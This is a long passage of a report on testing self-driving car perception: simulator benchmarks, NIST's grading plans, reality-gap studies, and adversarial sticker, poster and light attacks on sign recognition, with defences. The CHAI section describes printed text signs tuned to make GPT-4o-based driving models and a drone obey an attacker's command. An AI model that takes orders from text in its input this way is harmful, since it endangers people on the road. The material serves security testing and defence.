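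Sahu and colleagues built 76 roadworks layouts in CARLA and replayed each in clear weather, fog and a storm. Their main result is a driving score, which many CARLA benchmarks use. It is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. Under the rules in *AD²* (2026), the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.8 for running a stop sign. This score can rank cars in the wrong order for tests of doctored stop signs, because a car that runs one stop sign but finishes the route scores 80, while a car that stops safely after three quarters of the route scores 75.

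| Driving model | Clear | Fog | Storm | Collisions on 211 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++, camera and lidar | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 47 |
| BF++, camera | 65.8 | 64.1 | 59.0 | 45 |
| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 | About 244 |

A storm lowers the first three models' scores by 2 to 7 points, far less than the difference between good and poor models. Even the team's own BF++ collides about once in every four or five routes. The small effect of weather may come partly from the set-up. In the BF++ runs, a separate simulated lidar controlled the speed, and CARLA's fog doesn't affect that lidar, so the weather could disturb the steering but hardly the braking.

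Smoothness scores need even more care. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a popular set of 220 CARLA routes, depends largely on programming details and on how the software divides a drive into segments. The score's thresholds are designed for ten readings a second, and they don't transfer cleanly to a simulator that works differently.

### NIST's plan for grading decisions

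NIST wants to determine whether a car made a bad choice or had no good one, which a crash count doesn't show. In a project separate from the cybersecurity centre's work on perception, it plans to connect CARLA to any automated driving system through a standard interface and grade the system's actions. NIST would treat the system as a black box, so a manufacturer would not have to hand over its code. Open driving software such as Autoware would serve as the reference.

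The grading has four tiers. The example in the table is invented and uses the late reaction to a stationary obstacle described above.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track safety measures such as time-to-collision during the run | It falls to 1.5 seconds before the car reacts |
| 2 | Simulate ahead to predict the outcome | A collision at about 20 km/h |
| 3 | Simulate other choices afterwards and compare with the best | Reacting half a second earlier avoids it |
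| 4 | Look for patterns over many scenarios | The car often reacts late to vehicles stopped after a bend |

Tier 1 also includes post-encroachment time and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, so it suits crossing paths. The deceleration rate is the braking needed to avoid the crash, which is 2.5 m/s² for the 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second.

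When NIST last updated its description in April 2026, the testbed, the scenario suite and the measuring tools were still plans. CARLA, Autoware and the Safety Pool scenario library that NIST intends to draw on were already available, and NIST had a research vehicle. NIST plans to release the Tier 1 tools and a first set of scenarios at the end of the first of three phases, and to complete Tiers 3 and 4 only in the last, but it gives no dates. Physical tests would take place at an outside partner's site, and regulators and industry would decide what score is good enough.

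The plan may also leave out the hazards that concern the cybersecurity centre. NIST writes that the driving system will receive the "simulated world state". If that means a correct list of objects, stickers and fog cannot affect the result unless the tester inserts errors, as Nascimento and colleagues did. NIST justifies its emphasis on decisions by citing research that attributes two thirds of crashes to poor decisions rather than failure to see the hazard. That research presumably concerns human drivers, who rarely misread a stop sign because it has a sticker on it.

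### Scenarios from crash reports

Crash records are an obvious source of difficult situations for testing. NIST intends to use data from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The deliverables of an Arizona programme described in *av tep* include CARLA versions of 37 situations that, according to NHTSA, precede about 97% of crashes involving light vehicles. Nearly all of those crashes involve human drivers, so the list can miss situations that are difficult only for a machine.

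In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) drafted categories from 588 records of automated vehicle crashes, then added unusual cases from the news to arrive at 15 classes. They tested the classes on 116 California crash reports from 2023, naming the most important element in each.

| Where the problem lies | Classes, with number of crashes |
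|---|---|
| The car | Driver (14), software (6), mechanics (0), maintenance (0) |
| Natural environment | Pedestrians and riders (10), animals (1), lighting (0), weather (0) |
| Built environment | Other traffic (72), bumps and debris (4), potholes (2), flying objects (2), hanging objects (2), signs and markings (1), road surface (0) |

In two crashes that initially fit no category, someone opened the door of a parked car into the vehicle's path, so the researchers widened the "other traffic" category to include doors.

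A tester builds scenarios by breaking a real crash into its elements and varying each one. A night-time crash might involve a pedestrian, another vehicle, a traffic light, the lighting and the car's own software. Three versions of each of these five elements give 243 scenarios, most of which have never happened.

Fog and darkness may have contributed to some crashes even though the counts for weather and lighting are zero, because each crash is counted only under its main element and 101 of the 116 had several. Companies can also keep their cars parked in bad weather. Sampling test scenarios in proportion to these counts is reasonable for accidents but useless for attacks, because it would mostly select other people's driving and almost never an altered sign.

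In the taxonomy, "adversarial" covers anything that makes driving harder, whether or not someone intended it, so a rusty sign and a doctored one both belong to signs and markings. Saffary and colleagues suggest adding an attacker's degree of control in later work, which a security tester would need before using the scheme.

### Worlds rebuilt from real drives

Newer simulators avoid CARLA's artificial look by building a three-dimensional model of the street from a recorded drive. Software adjusts the model until images rendered from it match the recorded ones. It can then render the street from wherever the tested car goes.

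*Lao Siji* (2026) tests openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in three simulators of this kind: AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. Its AlpaSim test consists of one run in each of 433 scenes, kept separate from the 719 used in training. The street looks real, but the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the tested car slows down where the original driver did not, the vehicle behind drives into it.

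Testers deal with this by changing which collisions count against the car. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), which uses 913 AlpaSim scenes, counts a collision as the car's fault only if the car is hit at the front or side. This is fair to the driving software, but it leaves one of the main harms of an attack out of the at-fault rate, because a false detection that makes the car brake hard on a clear road may well cause a rear-end crash.

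*DriveE2E* (2025), another benchmark built from real traffic, acknowledges that other road users should ideally react to the tested car. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) adds traffic that behaves aggressively towards the tested car. Both approaches need a rule for how other drivers react, and any such rule is a guess about how people behave.

Rebuilt scenes also keep the weather of the original recording. To test fog, testers have to either record the street in fog or add fog to the rendered images. Added fog has the same weaknesses as other synthetic weather.

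A video model can generate a street for testing instead of relying on a recorded one. It produces each new frame from the previous frames and the car's last action, as the British company Wayve demonstrated with GAIA-1 in 2023. In principle, this gives a tester any street in any weather. But a pure video model keeps no exact record of where each object is, so collisions are hard to score. Like the generators that edited ACDC photographs, it may also change the content of the scene, and it may do so while the car is driving through it.

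### Closed roads, chambers and instrumented cars

Physical test sites create weather with real water instead of computer graphics. Jiang and colleagues made their rain recordings on the Virginia Smart Road, a closed highway near Blacksburg where towers beside the lanes can produce rain, snow and fog. Virginia Tech operates the road, and public agencies and companies can commission tests there. A tester can repeat the same approach to the same dummy in the same rain, by day and by night. This control allowed the team to report a distance in metres for each detector.

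Test fog has to be made indoors because wind thins it. The fog samples in Ulm's DENSE collection come from a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that belongs to Cerema, a French public research body. Its operators can hold the fog at a chosen visibility in metres, whereas CARLA's fog setting is a percentage. But the chamber is only about 30 metres long, and a car at 30 mph may need 50 metres to stop on a wet road, so tests there can't show whether the car would recognise a sign in time.

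In 2023, NIST planned its own indoor laboratory to test car sensors in mock road scenes. So far, its published evidence from a real vehicle consists of the two drives towards a stop sign.

An instrumented car lets testers combine a real street with artificial weather. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with parked cars, three curves and no lane markings. An onboard computer altered the camera images or lidar points before the driving software received them, but the brakes, tyres and delays were real. The team could choose from 72 effects, 41 for the camera and 31 for the lidar, and repeat the same effect at the same strength on every drive.

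They first scored the effects on recorded data, then drove with the effects applied. Some camera effects that barely changed the steering predictions on recordings still led to lane departures or collisions on the street. Others looked serious offline but had little visible effect on the drive. The lidar effects reduced detections more consistently, but the size of the reduction only weakly predicted which effects would cause a failure. A tester who used the offline scores to choose the ten most dangerous effects for road trials would probably have chosen several wrong ones.

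The camera software was a small network, trained on 150 drives, that steered directly from the image, so a commercial car might react quite differently. The team also simplified the fog, because detailed physical models of lidar in fog ran too slowly for a moving car. In the formula they used instead, a point at distance d survives with probability e^(−αd), so distant points are more likely to disappear, as in real fog. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the test on a robotaxi because they would need access to its sensor data while it drives.

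### The same course in simulation and in reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulator can mislead testers in two ways. It can give false confidence by hiding failures that happen on the road, or raise false alarms by showing failures that don't happen there. An earlier experiment found both kinds of error on one small track.

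Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a Donkey Car, a model car that any laboratory can build from an open-source design. They marked out a 4-by-4-metre indoor course and copied it into a simulator, with the obstacles in the same places. Motion-capture cameras located the car to within a millimetre. One of the two driving programs steered from camera images alone, and the other detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them.

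The team also tried two mixtures of real and simulated testing. In the first, the real car drove on the real floor, but the software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software received the real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| Program and course | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
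|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the camera program failed every run in simulation but drove perfectly in reality, while the lidar program passed every run in simulation but failed half its real runs. Anyone choosing between the two based on the simulation would have picked the wrong one. In the new room, the camera program failed every real run, but the failure did not appear in simulation.

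The lidar program had only eight runs in each setting. If it were equally reliable in both, a split as uneven as four failures against none would still occur about one time in 13. The camera result on the hard course would be much less likely to arise by chance, at less than one time in 100.

The team also traced the lidar failures to perception errors. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The average distance between the real and simulated paths, by a measure that compares their shape and order, fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulated lidar data had been too clean, so the simulation did not reproduce the kind of error that a test for fog or tampering is meant to find.

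The simulated mechanics were also inaccurate. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one. The radius of its left turns was 45% too small, while that of its right turns was off by about 14%, probably because the real car steered unevenly and the model did not. The software corrects its steering as it drives, so these errors mattered less on the course than they would in an emergency stop, where there is no time for correction.

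Mixed reality matched the number of failures on every course. That is encouraging, but the test was easy because only the obstacles were virtual, while the room, floor, camera and car were real. The result is little evidence of how well mixed reality would reproduce fog, which changes every pixel. Tests with a model car at walking pace also can't show how a two-tonne vehicle would behave on a wet road.

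Few larger comparisons examine whether a test would give the same result in simulation and in the real world, which is the most important question here. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between the two and found that 94% reported some measurement or validation. Only 61 of them combined more than one type of measure, such as sensor data accuracy and vehicle behaviour. The rest may show that a simulated image looks right or that a simulated car turns correctly, but not that the car would stop at the same signs as a real one.

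## Deliberate attacks on research models and on production cars

A sticker that fools a recognition model in a laboratory may not affect a production car. Researchers have published attacks on traffic signs since at least 2017, but for years they tested them on at most one production car. When a team tested several cars, most of the attacks failed. One reason for the failures also makes false signs a more serious threat than hidden ones.

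### How a pattern hides a sign

A recognition model calculates a confidence score from pixel values. Anyone with a copy of the model can work out, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would lower the score for "stop sign". Changing one pixel hardly affects the score, but software can change thousands at once, each in the direction that lowers it. Random specks don't add up this way, because some raise the score and others lower it.

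In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the image of the car ahead in recorded drives and measured openpilot's estimate of its distance. When that car was within 20 metres, random noise changed the estimate by an average of 0.3 metres, while a pattern calculated from the model changed it by 34 metres.

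An attacker hides a real sign by lowering its score below the detection threshold. To create a false sign, the attacker instead looks for a poster that scores highly as a stop sign but doesn't look like one to people.

On a real road, an attacker controls only the printed pattern, and the camera's image of it differs from the print. A stop sign that is 75 pixels wide at 10 metres is 19 pixels wide at 40, so fine detail disappears. Printers can't reproduce every colour, the camera is at an angle to the sign, and the sun may wash out part of it. Attack designers therefore score each candidate pattern on many views and keep those that work on average. RP2, an early attack from 2018, also confines the pattern to the sign's surface and penalises colours that don't print well.

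Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* that repeated textures which mislead depth estimation in digital images perform poorly as printed patches. Even a printed pattern that works on average can fail at some distances. In a later reproduction, RP2 hid a stop sign in almost every frame from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

Distances in tests with small prints also don't carry over directly to a street. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patterns along the edges of signs, which were printed on A4 paper and photographed from several distances and angles. A4 paper is 21 cm wide and a common American stop sign is about 76 cm wide, so a print at 5 metres looks as large as a real sign at about 18 metres.

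### False signs outdoors

An attacker usually has no copy of the software in the target car, but can design the pattern on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

Older patterns work poorly on models they weren't designed for. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) pasted a pattern from 2019 into 1,000 background images. The model it was designed on falsely detected a stop sign in 98.6% of them, but six of seven other models did so in less than 7%. The researchers also made their own false signs with an image generator, and these look more like logos or street art than coloured noise. They fooled the eight models in 42% to 100% of the images.

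They also printed the false signs as 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. A YOLOv5 detector detected the intended sign in 83.3% of frames, averaged over distance, angle and light. The false stop sign worked in 85% of frames in sunshine and 48% at night, while the false 5 km/h limit worked in more than 96% of frames in all three lighting conditions.

Results from pasted images and filmed posters sometimes differed. DETR, one of the other models, reported a stop sign in 42% of the pasted images but in 99% of the frames filmed in sunshine. The camera faced the posters straight on, which may explain part of the gap, but testing only pasted images would have made DETR seem fairly resistant.

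The posters are also not discreet enough for the attack. Of 121 people, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, and only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life.

### Signs that give orders

Some newer driving software passes the camera image to a model that also processes text and outputs words, such as "stop" or "turn left". A sign that people can read easily can mislead such a model. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DriveLM, a research system that prompts a model with a chain of questions about a driving scene before choosing an action. The attack software varies a sign's wording and appearance and keeps versions that mislead the model on several images of a scene. It needs access only to the model's answers.

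DriveLM, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model, chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of the images used to design the signs, and at almost the same rate on new images. The images were still photographs of driving scenes with the sign added digitally. The team then printed signs for a miniature car. Another miniature car blocked its path, so the correct action was to stop.

| Test | Model | Attacker's answer without the sign (%) | With the sign (%) |
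|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.9 |
| DriveLM, new images | InternVL | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3 | 87.8 |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Miniature car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3 | 92.5 |
| Miniature car, sign to the side | InternVL | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's answer in a third of the untouched driving images, so adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o being better at reading text. If so, improving a model's reading could make it easier to attack. The miniature-car figures count wrong answers to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. A separate closed-loop test used a simulated drone that always landed on a clear roof when there was no attack. With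 a "Safe to land" sign on a debris-covered roof, it landed on that roof in 92% of runs.

In most of the tests, the sign's wording mattered more than its look. Signs meant to make DriveLM proceed worked on GPT-4o in 66% of cases with well-chosen words in plain black and white, and in 84% with tuned colours and layout. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle might hit something if it moved forward, then told it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

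One proposed defence is to train models to ignore text in the scene, but a car can't ignore all of it because a handwritten "road closed" board may be genuine. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink* (2026) cautions that the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. The tests used general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current robotaxi's software would perform.

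### A dataset of attacks

Most driving datasets contain no attacks. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced one that does, CADA, which has 18,808 altered images or videos, each paired with a question and a correct answer. It has four levels of severity, and the clean versions serve as level 0.

Only 560 of the 18,808 items (3%) are traffic signs with a printable patch. The rest have faint noise over the whole image or video. An attacker would have to alter the camera feed to use that noise against a car, which is ordinary hacking rather than a physically realizable attack. A tester interested in printed patches should therefore report the sign results separately.

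| Test (score out of 100) | Clean | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, driving scenes | 44.9 | 40.5 | 35.6 |
| DriveLM, driving scenes | 53.6 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
| Dolphins, traffic signs | 56.6 | 54.2 | 46.5 |

On the signs, the largest patch is a quarter of the image's width and height, so it covers about 6% of the image. It is placed at random, and some of the ten-point loss may come from hiding part of the sign. Testing a plain grey patch of the same size would show how much, but the published results don't include that test.

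The team's physical test has the same gap. On a model track, two small robot cars steered by Dolphins and a second language model completed 13 of 18 runs without patches and 2 of 18 with patches on a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but any bright object stuck to the sign might have caused some of it.

Like any fixed set of attacks, CADA is useful mainly for comparing models whose makers haven't trained them on it.

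### Stripes that change the distance

Some attacks leave the object recognisable and change how far away it seems. A pair of cameras measures depth from the sideways shift of each point between the left and right images:

distance = focal length × gap between cameras ÷ shift

When two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sit 30 cm apart, a point 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between their images. The software finds this shift by matching details in the two images. If a surface has identical stripes every 10 pixels, the software can match a stripe to its neighbour. It then measures a shift of 30 pixels, which puts the surface at 10 metres, or 10 pixels, which puts it at 30.

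The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reported that this weakness affects several sensors, conventional depth programs and AI models. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The team worked in simulation and with a real vehicle at the university's closed test facility. The announcement establishes that the effect exists but gives no success rates.

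Rampazzi points out that a striped fence can have the same effect without an attacker, so this is a difficult condition as well as an adversarial one. Her team changed the depth software to recognise repetition and avoid choosing a wrong match, which should help in both cases. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) also attacks stereo depth, but with patterns that blend the target into its background.

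Lidar or radar would give a car a second measurement of distance, which would make the attack harder but not impossible, because other sensors have weaknesses too. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack on lidar that keeps the false points consistent with the camera image, so software combining the two sensors accepts them. University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* reports that heat sources can make thermal cameras miss obstacles or detect ones that aren't there.

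Attackers can also use light instead of print. Gupta and Passerone list flickering LEDs that produce stripes in the camera image but are invisible to people, and patches that alter a sign only when headlights shine on them. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* (2025) describes projected light that fills the image with fake objects, which delays the perception software.

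The main laboratory results come from quite different kinds of test:

| Attack | Photographs or film | Simulation | Miniature car | Full-size vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False signs from an image generator | Posters filmed outdoors | CARLA | No | Two production cars |
| CHAI's written commands | Driving photographs | Drone only | Yes | No |
| CADA's noise and patches | Driving images and signs | CARLA, with noise | Two | No |
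| Florida's repeated patterns | Several sensors and models | Yes | No | Research vehicle, closed site |

### Three attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of traffic sign attacks on production cars, which they presented at the 2025 NDSS security symposium as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, each with a camera that reads traffic signs and shows them on the dashboard. They don't identify the four, but say they came from a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, which gave the team five sign functions to attack.

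The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. The rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the original surrogate models. The team then designed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, producing six stickers for each type of sign.

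The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with a light meter to keep conditions similar. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the car's normal reading range, and approached at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The cars read the unaltered signs every time.

| Sign function | Successful attack runs | Remembered a sign after it was gone |
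|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 18 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 of 18 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |

Two stickers, one from RP2 and one from SIB, hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three of their runs. The other 28 combinations of sticker and sign-recognition function never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests on other models. FTE had the highest success rate in those papers, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

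An attack's results on research models are therefore a poor predictor of its success on production cars, and can either overstate or understate it. RP2's original transfer rate was only 18.9%, but one version of it worked every time on a car from a major brand.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 71%, and one that succeeded every time could have a rate as low as 29%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would be unlikely to change the results, since no combination gave mixed outcomes. That is reasonable for the overall pattern but not for any single sticker. They also estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is much too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four.

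These cars were also not driverless, and the test measured what appeared on their dashboards. A robotaxi with a detailed map and several cameras might do better.

### Signs that the car remembers

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a real sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 reacted every time as though the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, a behavior the team calls spatial memorization.

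A car with such a memory needs to recognise a real sign only once, so an attack that hides the sign has to work at every moment when the car could memorise it, while a false sign has to work only once. Success rates averaged over frames don't show this difference. Suppose a hiding attack and a false sign each work in every frame during half of the approach and in none during the other half. Both average 50%, but only the false sign fools the car.

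The team therefore proposed two scores, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for false, or "appearing", signs. They divide the approach into n sections and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, f₁ to fₙ. Then:

SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

with k = d ÷ (n × v × t)

Here d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time the car must detect the sign to memorise it. The car travels v × t metres in that time, so it has d ÷ (v × t) chances to memorise the sign, and k is the number of those chances in each section.

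| Hiding attack, tested on the model it was designed for | Average over frames (%) | SysHA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 |

Against six other research models, the three attacks averaged 39.1% over frames and 12.6% on SysHA. The SysHA average is much closer to the 6.7% measured on the cars.

The scores depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parking-roof test showed only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over values of t from 0.05 seconds to one second. For SIB at 30 mph, the formula gives about 70% if the car needs a full second and less than 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds, so the 45.1% is an average of widely differing scores.

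Memory also can't fully explain the results. Car 1 had none and resisted all six stickers, while Car 2 stored stop signs in memory and was the only car fooled. Many of the stickers probably didn't transfer to the cars' recognition models.

The low speed may also have protected the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so it gets 22 one-second chances to memorise the sign. At 30 mph, it gets fewer than four. By the team's formula, an attack that works 90% of the time throughout the approach would succeed in 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The rooftop result could therefore understate the danger at normal speeds.

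### Twenty chances

A simpler case shows why memorising signs helps against one kind of attack but hurts against the other. Suppose a car gets 20 independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and memorises the sign after one success.

Suppose a car has 20 chances to detect a sign and stores the sign if it detects it even once. A sticker that hides a real sign 90% of the time must then work 20 times in a row, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A false sign that fools the model only 10% of the time needs to work just once, so it succeeds in about 88% of approaches. The car therefore stores the real sign and the false one equally often, because the model detects each with a probability of 10% at every chance.

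In practice, the chances aren't independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. If the 20 chances behave like four independent ones, hiding succeeds 66% of the time and the false sign 34%. If they are completely dependent, the rates return to 90% and 10%.

A designer could make the car wait for three detections before it memorises a sign. With 20 independent chances to detect the sign, that cuts the false sign's success from 88% to 32%, but it raises the hiding attack's success from 12% to 68%. No threshold improves both, so the choice depends on whether missing a sign or obeying a false one does more harm. Missing a stop sign is usually worse than obeying a false one, but obeying a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a rear-end crash.

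Tests of false signs on production cars fit this reasoning. Ma and colleagues drove two cars from leading brands past false signs ten times in each scenario, clearing the car's memory between runs. The dashboard showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The 6.7% figure comes from a different attack on different cars, so comparing the two doesn't cleanly measure how much easier attacks with false signs are. The team recorded only the display and doesn't report that either car braked.

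The evidence for braking comes from the CARLA simulator, where a car stopped for the false stop sign in 10 of 10 runs. It never stopped for three older false signs. The car could recognise one of those only within about 15 metres, too late to affect its decision, so a short recognition range can still limit a false sign's effect even when the car has a good memory.

### What defences achieve

Chen and colleagues compared several defences on two tasks: openpilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead and YOLOv8's detection of stop signs. All the attacks were digital changes to recorded images. The table gives the average error in distance under the strongest attack. A positive error means that openpilot overestimates the distance and so may brake too late.

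| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | None |
| Blurring the image slightly | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Using fewer colour levels | +28.9 m | +0.9 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | None |
| Repairing the image with a diffusion model | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 seconds |

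Random changes to the image almost remove the error at close range but make distant cars seem 21 metres too near, which could cause needless braking. Diffusion repair works well, but at 30 mph a car travels 13 to 27 metres in the time it takes to repair one image. Training on a mixture of attacks looks best in this table, but the model trained this way misjudged distant cars by 43 metres when the images contained only random noise, which had barely affected the original model.

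Training a detector on one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. A stop-sign detector trained on RP2 examples scored 41% mAP against a simple attack called FGSM, compared with 73% for the detector without that training. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent altered copies of an image similarly, brought only modest gains.

The stop-sign results need careful interpretation because random noise reduced the undefended detector's mAP to 70%, while the supposedly strongest attack left it at 95%. An optimised attack should do more damage than noise, so the optimisation probably worked poorly. If the attack was weak, a high score after a defence is little evidence that the defence works. Chen and colleagues also tested their defences on attack images made in advance, but a real attacker could design a new pattern against the defended model.

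*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) tests a defence that uses a medium-range and a long-range camera. The defence simplifies each image, favours the camera whose model has lower uncertainty, and takes a weighted vote over five to seven successive frames. It reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%, and voting gave the largest single improvement. Attacks aimed at the defence itself succeeded 26.4% of the time, which removed about 43% of the gain.

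Their "attacks" include rain, glare and dirt, so the percentages mix difficult conditions with deliberate attacks. The team rephotographed only 15 altered scenes in the real world, which they acknowledge is too few for statistics. Voting also delays a decision by about 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 3 metres.

A vote over 0.2 seconds suits brief errors, such as those caused by a flash of glare. But a sticker stays on the sign for the whole approach, and if it causes the same error in all seven frames, the vote will return that error.

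### Checking perception against motion

Observing objects for longer allows a different kind of check, because they move in predictable ways. NCCoE's plan to detect attacks from the outputs of perception and motion forecasting presumably relies on this, though its public description doesn't explain the method.

If the car ahead is 15 metres away and travelling at the same speed, a forecast will put it at about 15 metres a tenth of a second later. If an attack then adds 34 metres to the estimate, the car would have had to pull away at 340 metres per second, so software can reject the estimate without knowing anything about the attack.

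A sign's position is even easier to predict, because the sign doesn't move. For a car travelling at 30 mph, a stop sign 40 metres ahead should be 38.7 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. If the sign disappears with nothing blocking it, something is wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a false sign on the back of a vehicle or on a T-shirt. A sign moving with the traffic would immediately fail this position check.

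A poster at the roadside would still pass the check because it stays where a real sign would. The check also doesn't help if the car misses the sign from the start, as the detectors did on NIST's second real drive, because there is no earlier position to forecast from. An attack that shifts an object gradually could also stay within the error that any forecast has to allow.

Innocent causes can produce the same signals as an attack. An ambulance that pulls in front of a sign makes it disappear from view, and a sign that first becomes visible at 13 metres may have been behind a parked van. To distinguish these cases from an attack, the software has to identify what is blocking the view, using the same perception system that may be under attack.

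There is little published evidence, and none of it comes from a production car under a sticker attack. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) uses a model of how a vehicle should behave to detect abnormal readings. The researchers drove a miniature car, blinded its depth camera with a laser, and published about 45,000 normal data points and 44,000 recorded under attack. A blinded camera is probably much easier to detect than a plausible but false sign. Such data would still let outsiders compare detectors, and NCCoE's planned dataset could let them do the same for full-size cars.

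*AD²* tests a detector that looks for attacks by comparing each set of images from three cameras with the set taken a twentieth of a second earlier. The tests used three kinds of image attack in CARLA. Data from an attack that blurs the image stood out from clean driving data, but data from the other two overlapped with it. The training and test images came from different routes but contained the same three attacks, so the test doesn't measure how the detector would handle a new attack.

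A detector also needs a safe response to an alarm. If the car ignores the suspicious object, it may ignore a real stop sign that is dirty. If it brakes, an attacker can stop traffic by setting off the alarm on purpose. Slowing down gives the cameras more time to recognise a real sign, but in a system that remembers the signs it detects, it also gives a false sign more chances to be accepted.

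## What deployed robotaxis have got wrong

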